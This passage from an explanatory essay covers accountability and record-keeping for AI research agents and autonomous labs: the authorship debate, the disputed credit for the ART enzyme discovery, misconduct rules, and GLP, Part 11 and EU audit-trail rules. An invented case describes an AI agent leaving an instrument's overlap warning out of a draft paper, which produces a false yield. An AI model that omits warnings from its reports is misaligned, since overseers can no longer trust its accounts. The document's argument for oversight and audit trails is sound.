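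Companies have good reasons to hesitate before reporting problems. A report could reveal which compounds they are working on, lead to a penalty or embarrass a supplier they depend on. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. As a partial solution, a White House task force recently recommended giving companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, and making reporting requirements clearer and less repetitive (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Laboratories differ from computer networks, but similar protection would give companies much the same incentive to report. A company could also use a report to escape the consequences of serious negligence, so any protection should have limits.

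Another laboratory can learn from a report that gives the robot's model, the action it was performing, the fault, how someone noticed it and what fixed it. That laboratory rarely needs confidential details such as the name of the compound or the customer. A trusted third party could remove these details before sharing the report, and keep a way to contact the laboratory that reported the fault if a serious hazard emerged.

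Near-miss reports also seem to take little time to write if the execution record already exists. If each report takes one hour, a laboratory with two near misses a month would need 24 hours a year to write them. Reconstructing an incident from scattered files would take much longer, so a laboratory without an execution record might reasonably report only the serious cases.

Voluntary reports would not show which laboratories are safest. A laboratory that reports 20 near misses may have worse robots than one that reports two, or it may have better sensors and more honest staff. Ranking laboratories by these counts would also give them a reason to stop reporting.

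## Who answers for an error, and what records do the rules require?

Suppose a university chemist publishes a paper reporting that a recipe with three parts of oxidant gives a dye yield of 80 per cent. Other chemists try the recipe and get 55 per cent. A remote laboratory ran the original experiment, and an AI agent analysed the measurements and drafted the paper.

An investigation finds several small failures. An update to the instrument's software had widened the default peak boundaries, so part of a by-product was counted as dye. The remote laboratory did not measure a reference sample after installing the update. The agent received a warning that two peaks overlapped but did not mention the warning in the draft. The chemist approved the draft without opening the curves, and the journal's reviewers never received them.

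Accountability is the duty of an identified person or institution to explain an error, correct it and bear the consequences. In this invented case, six parties might have a share of that duty:

| Party | What it could have known | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Two peaks overlapped | Raw curve, and a log of the files the chemist opened before approving the paper |
| University | Nobody had to check results written by an AI agent | Research policies and training records |
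| Remote laboratory | Nobody had measured a reference sample since the update | Software update log and calibration record |
| Instrument maker | The update changed the default boundaries | Release notes, test results and customer complaints |
| Model developer | The model tends to leave warnings out of reports | Test results for that version of the model |
| Journal | The reviewers had no raw data | Submission files and reviewers' reports |

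The chemist controls only a few of these records. Unless the contract with the remote laboratory covers calibration and update logs, the chemist may be unable to find out why the yield was wrong.

Dates in the records can shift responsibility. If the release notes described the new boundaries, the remote laboratory should have read them. If the maker learned of the problem in April and told nobody until July, it bears more of the responsibility. The laboratory would still bear some, because it would have found the change itself by running a reference sample.

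Causing an error is different from being responsible for it. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles, so the parent who should have been watching is responsible. Similarly, the agent caused the omission, but the chemist had the duty to check the draft. The remote laboratory had a separate duty to keep its instrument accurate, which the chemist's mistake does not cancel.

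Legal liability may be assigned differently. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds fundamental gaps in the law on AI agents, especially for model developers. The chemist may therefore be liable for the agent's omission and unable to recover anything from the company that built the agent.

### The duty to correct

The paper needs correcting whoever was at fault. According to Resnik and colleagues, the duties of people who use AI agents include answering other scientists' questions, sharing data and code, and sending the journal a correction or retraction if necessary. The chemist can do all of this before anyone settles how to divide the blame. Delay harms readers, as it did during the 26 months before the A-Lab paper was corrected.

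The chemist can correct only one paper. Suppose the remote laboratory measured samples for 40 customers after the update and before anyone discovered the fault. Only the laboratory can identify the other 39 customers, and only the instrument maker can warn every laboratory that installed the update.

An institution can also act on a paper by one of its researchers. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a 2024 preprint and that the paper should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) had discussed the preprint, so the magazine added an editor's note with the university's statement. Other articles that cite a withdrawn paper may never get such a note.

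### Why an AI agent cannot be an author

The chemist might want to name the agent as a co-author, since it did most of the analysis and writing. Resnik and colleagues argue against this in an October 2026 paper. They say an author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work and give valid consent to its publication, which only a moral agent can do. A moral agent understands a duty and has an internal motivation to fulfil it. They find insufficient evidence that current AI agents have the properties moral agency requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness and moral emotions. For the same reason, they object to calling these systems "scientists".

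The third step is the most open to dispute. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar and would grant current AI systems a degree of moral agency, and that future systems may qualify. But the practical case against AI authors doesn't depend on whether they are moral agents, because an agent cannot lose a grant or a job for fabricating data, and its developer may withdraw the model before anyone asks it about the paper.

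Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, challenges the first step instead. Levy agrees that an AI system cannot answer for a paper but argues that scientific authorship doesn't require this. Large collaborations make the argument plausible, since a crystallographer on a paper with 100 authors may be unable to defend the statistics, yet nobody calls their authorship improper. Levy suggests three options: drop responsibility as a criterion, keep it and substantially change current practice, or require each author to take responsibility only for their own intellectual contribution.

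Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must be responsible when data cannot be reproduced or images look fabricated, particularly if the results affect public health. This is a good reason for every paper to have at least one author who can answer for it, but a weaker reason to require that of every author, so it doesn't fully answer Levy.

Another objection is that a paper may have no eligible author if an agent did nearly all the work. Resnik and colleagues would require people to contribute more, preferably from the start. If it is too late for that, a person could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat some of the experiments. They admit that late involvement is not ideal. Still, auditing the data or repeating experiments would be useful whoever receives credit, and either could have exposed the false yield in the dye experiment.

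Changing the law might not settle the question either. American law already treats corporations as persons for many purposes and lets them own patents that human inventors transfer to them, but a corporation cannot be an inventor. Resnik and colleagues also argue that legal status wouldn't give an AI agent the moral capacities that authorship requires.

Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, says that being an author means authorising a paper as a fair account of its evidence more than it means writing the text. By this standard, the chemist's serious failure was vouching for a yield without looking at the curve, and using an agent to draft the paper was a minor issue.

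### What users of AI agents owe

Resnik and colleagues say that people who use AI research agents have a duty to oversee them, disclose the agents' contributions and answer for the research after publication. They recommend supervising an agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make mistakes and need criticism. However, an agent may not remember last month's experiment, as a graduate student usually would.

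Disclosure should cover the agent's name, model and version, and what it contributed, including whether it designed or ran experiments. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the ORCID numbers that identify researchers. If an agent often omits warnings, the identifier would help people find its other papers. But developers update agents frequently, so somebody would have to decide when an updated agent needs a new identifier.

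Journals broadly agree that AI systems cannot be authors, but they ask for different amounts of information about how AI was used. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publish rules that many journals follow. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes the ICMJE's rule from 2023, and *AI and authorship* sets out more detailed journal norms from September 2026. In December, *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposed going further.

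| Source | Status | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | Guidance to journals | Which AI tool they used, and how |
| ICMJE | Recommendation to journals | Whether they used AI, disclosed at submission |
| *AI and authorship* | Journal norms | Tool, version, provider, dates of use and specific tasks |
| Resnik and colleagues | Proposal | The agent's precise contributions, and technical details such as its training data |
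| Trattner | Proposal | Which choices the AI shaped, in a short record kept during the work |

The chemist could satisfy the September 2026 disclosure norms by naming the agent, its version and the dates, and stating that the agent analysed the curves and drafted the text. A reader would still not know that the agent had chosen to ignore an overlap warning. Trattner's record could include that choice, if whoever kept the record recognised that the agent had made a choice.

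A ban on AI authors also gives researchers a reason to play down what an agent did, since they can then take the credit. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* proposes four levels of AI contribution (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer), each with its own form of credit. This system could encourage disclosure, but it would need reliable records of who did what, because a company selling an agent would benefit from claiming the highest level.

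### Blaming people for systems they could not supervise

The strictest version of these duties can seem unfair because it holds principal investigators responsible for an agent, when they are not usually held fully responsible for misconduct by their students and staff. The volume of work in autonomous laboratories makes supervision even harder. Reviewing each of the more than 36,000 reactions in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment for one minute would take a person over 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

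Resnik and colleagues sympathize with this concern but reject the alternative, in which nobody is responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* calls that situation a "responsibility gap" and suggests new roles such as AI-validation specialists. A specialist would help only if they had the authority to stop an experiment and access to its records; otherwise, they would be blamed for errors they could not prevent.

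Supervisors can check a random sample instead of everything. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen reactions and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a minute each, this takes five hours. But among 36,000 reactions, a 1 per cent fault rate would still mean 360 faulty ones, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer would recognise every fault. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, reviewers who had only a paper and its code found almost none of the planted errors, so an approval based on those materials offers little protection.

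Hosseini (2026), who also co-wrote the October paper, argues more radically in *Does science need autonomous AI?* that using people to verify opaque autonomous systems makes them secondary in their own field. Hosseini says science should instead use AI to check and strengthen people's work. This would avoid much of the supervision problem, but it would also give up experiments that a machine can choose and run overnight, and it wouldn't help anyone who already has to answer for an autonomous laboratory.

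The most reasonable reply separates the duty to correct an error from blame for it. A scientist who publishes a result can fairly be expected to explain and correct it, even if nobody could have foreseen the fault. Blame should depend on what that person could have known and done. The chemist could have opened the curve in a minute, but the graduate student who gets the A-Lab's alerts at night may have had no say in how much the robots do unattended.

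Scientists seem to accept that they remain responsible for how a delegated task gets done. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 and based on interviews with 17 scientists, starts from that position. Someone who delegates data analysis to an agent therefore needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible.

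### Who discovered the ART system?

Credit can be as hard to assign as blame. On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system, called ART, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a row of repeated DNA sequences, like the repeats that were the first sign of CRISPR.

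*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents identified about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours. People did all the laboratory work, so this was not an autonomous laboratory, but the dispute over credit would be much the same in one.

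Descriptions of Claude's role vary. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Reuters used the word "helped" in its headline, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

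The technical report is more precise because it separates two phases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes it as describing a search "without human intervention", which ended with written reports for human reviewers. In the next phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The claim of autonomy therefore fits the search much better than the analysis. The report's title credits the agents with the discovery, but all six listed authors are people.

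One of biologists' two main objections was that the agents had not discovered very much. Earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and nobody yet knows what ART does or has shown that its enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery will come when someone works out what the cluster does.

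The other objection was that another team had found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared unpublished information with Claude (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

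Different records would be needed to settle each part of the dispute:

| Question | Best evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the repeats during the search? | Session transcripts | Anthropic |
| Who chose ART from the leading candidates? | A dated decision record with the reasons | Anthropic |
| Who found the system first? | Dated notes, code and analyses | Both groups |
| Did the model learn about it from Mestre's conversations? | Records of the training data | Anthropic |
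| What does the system do? | Further experiments | Nobody yet |

Yoon and colleagues use the transcripts to show that Claude examined the DNA sequences directly and recognised the unusual repeats, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of what happened during the search, but it can't show what the model had learned beforehand. A model trained on a description of ART might still appear, in its transcript, to notice the repeats for the first time. An independent check of the training data would be stronger evidence. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's conversations.

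Even complete records would not settle whether an AI system can make a discovery, because philosophers disagree about what discovery requires. Some hold that a discoverer needs capacities such as understanding and awareness of its own reasoning. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this and argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, which an AI system could do. The Nobel committees don't have to take a side yet, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for the prizes, as Scientific American notes.

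Claude cannot take over the duty to correct the report, no matter who receives the credit. If the repeats turned out to have another explanation, the six authors and Anthropic would have to correct it. A company that credits its model with a discovery gains publicity for its product, so readers have good reason to ask for the decision record behind the claim.

### When does an error become misconduct?

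Most errors are not misconduct. The main American regulation, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes leaving out results so that the research record is inaccurate, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). The current text, which the eCFR shows as it stood in August 2026, sets three further conditions for a finding:

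- the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field
- the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly
- the evidence makes the allegation more likely true than false

Investigators must also consider credible evidence of honest error. The chemist did not intend to hide the overlap warning, so a finding of misconduct would probably depend on whether approving the paper without checking the curves was reckless. Resnik and colleagues have argued that using AI in research without reviewing its output is reckless. They also recognise that charging a scientist with misconduct performed by an agent would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how recklessness differs from negligence. A log showing that the chemist opened 20 of the 100 curves could make a large difference.

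The 2024 revision changed how the regulation treats missing records and applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026. Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* reproduces the earlier wording.

| What happened to the records | 2005 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher destroyed them after learning of the allegation | Could be evidence of misconduct | Evidence of misconduct if the destruction was intentional or knowing |
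| The researcher claims to have them but refuses to provide them | Could be evidence of misconduct | Evidence of misconduct |
| The researcher never kept them | Could be evidence of misconduct, under certain conditions | Not listed as evidence of misconduct |

The last row matters most for autonomous laboratories. If nobody saved an agent's messages, their absence no longer counts as evidence of misconduct under this clause. This protects researchers from punishment for a gap they did not create, but weakens the incentive to keep logs. A researcher without logs may still struggle to show that an error was honest.

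Institutions have to secure the relevant records when they open an inquiry. The Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) recommends an audit trail of the whole study, with raw data files and their metadata instead of screenshots. It also mentions shared instruments, as well as orders and results from outside facilities, both common in autonomous laboratories. It doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers whatever the researcher used to generate data and draw conclusions, so an agent's transcript would very likely count as a research record.

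The institution must keep this evidence, including physical objects, for seven years after the proceedings end. The regulation does not require laboratories to keep all their data for seven years. However, allegations can generally concern conduct up to six years old, or older if the researcher has since reused or cited the disputed material. A laboratory that deletes its raw data after three years could therefore face an allegation it cannot answer.

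If the investigation finds misconduct, the final report must name the people responsible and state whether any publications need correction or retraction. The report cannot name an AI agent as one of those people. If the investigation finds only an honest error, the paper still needs correcting, but the regulation leaves that mostly to the authors, the institution and the journal.

### What an audit trail must contain

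Stricter rules apply when a company uses laboratory results to support a product's approval. Suppose a company wants to sell the orange dye as a food colouring in the United States and has to test its safety in rats. Two sets of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations would apply to that study. Good laboratory practice (GLP), in 21 CFR Part 58, governs how the company conducts and documents the study, and 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records and signatures that FDA rules require.

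Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with a time stamp for every entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Earlier information must remain visible. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself and let FDA inspectors read and copy it.

Suppose an analyst finds that the software's peak boundary included a by-product when it measured the dye in a sample of rat feed. The entry for the correction might look like this:

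| Item | Example | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | May 14, 2026, 09:42:10 | Part 11 and GLP |
| Action | Changed the end of the peak from 4.60 to 4.45 minutes | Part 11 |
| Original result, still visible | 80 milligrams of dye per kilogram of feed | Part 11 and GLP |
| New result | 55 milligrams per kilogram | Part 11 |
| Responsible person | The analyst's name | GLP |
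| Reason | The original boundary included a by-product | GLP |

This record would let an inspector see both results and judge whether the change was justified. It would not show whether the robot had taken the right sample of feed, or what an AI agent had read before suggesting the new boundary. Part 11 was written in the 1990s with human operators in mind. It requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, so an agent could propose the correction but could not sign for it. If all automated work ran under a shared account, the audit trail would not identify the controller.

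In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's specific audit-trail requirements but would continue to enforce the underlying rules, such as GLP. GLP requires the reason for a change and the name of the responsible person to be recorded, so a safety study still needs both.

GLP also assigns responsibility more clearly than most academic research does. A study director is responsible overall for how the study is done, interpreted and reported. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the work, inspects the study. If an agent misread a curve in a GLP study, the study director would have to answer for it.

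### European rules for making medicines

A company that makes medicines for the European Union must follow the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. Annex 11 of these rules covers computerised systems. Under its 2011 version, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether their systems need to record all relevant changes and deletions automatically in an audit trail. They must document the reason for each change or deletion and review the audit trails regularly.

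In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The draft would allow AI in critical manufacturing tasks only if the model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input. This would exclude generative AI, such as language models, and models that keep learning during use. Trained staff could use generative AI for less critical tasks, but would remain responsible for checking its output.

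The draft would bar the dye laboratory's closed loop from controlling a critical step in making a medicine, because the loop's optimiser updates its model after each run. A company could still use the loop to develop a recipe and then keep that recipe unchanged in production. Final rules can differ from consultation drafts, so a manufacturer needs to check the text in force before relying on this distinction.

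### Laboratories outside the rules

Most academic autonomous laboratories do not have to keep a regulated audit trail. GLP excludes basic exploratory studies of whether a substance might be useful, and studies of its physical or chemical characteristics. The safety study of the dye would be covered, but the search for the best recipe would not. How the main rules apply depends on funding and purpose:

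| Laboratory | US health research misconduct rules | GLP and Part 11 | EU manufacturing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| University biologists with a grant from the National Institutes of Health | Yes | No, for exploratory work | No |
| University materials scientists with Energy Department funding | No, although other agencies have their own misconduct policies | No | No |
| Contractor testing the safety of a food colouring for an FDA application | Only with Public Health Service support | Yes | No |
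| Company doing basic biology with its own money | No | No | No |
| Factory making a medicine for sale in the EU | No | Other FDA rules if it also sells in the US | Yes |

This arrangement makes sense for protecting patients and consumers, since a mistake in a safety study can hurt people directly. But a false result from an exploratory laboratory can also waste other researchers' time or lead a company to pursue a useless drug. A misconduct investigation is a poor substitute for an audit trail, because investigators can collect only the records that somebody happened to keep.

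### What federal funders ask for

Public funders could fill part of this gap, since they can make record-keeping a condition of a grant. The Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, aims to connect AI models, automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. Scientific American reports that the programme includes a $47 million automated system from Ginkgo at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The November 2025 executive order that launched the mission requires the Energy Secretary to identify initial data and models, with metadata and provenance tracking as part of that work, but it doesn't define what provenance must include. A file that names only the instrument and the date might count, even though nobody could tell from it why an agent chose the experiment.

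The National Science Foundation is supporting programmable laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. Erwin Gianchandani, who oversees technology and partnerships there, told Scientific American that his team was trying to set standards for hardware, software, data collection and sharing, and cloud storage. The standards were still in development in mid-2026. If they cover only data format, two laboratories could correctly exchange a yield figure of 80 per cent without sending the overlap warning with it.
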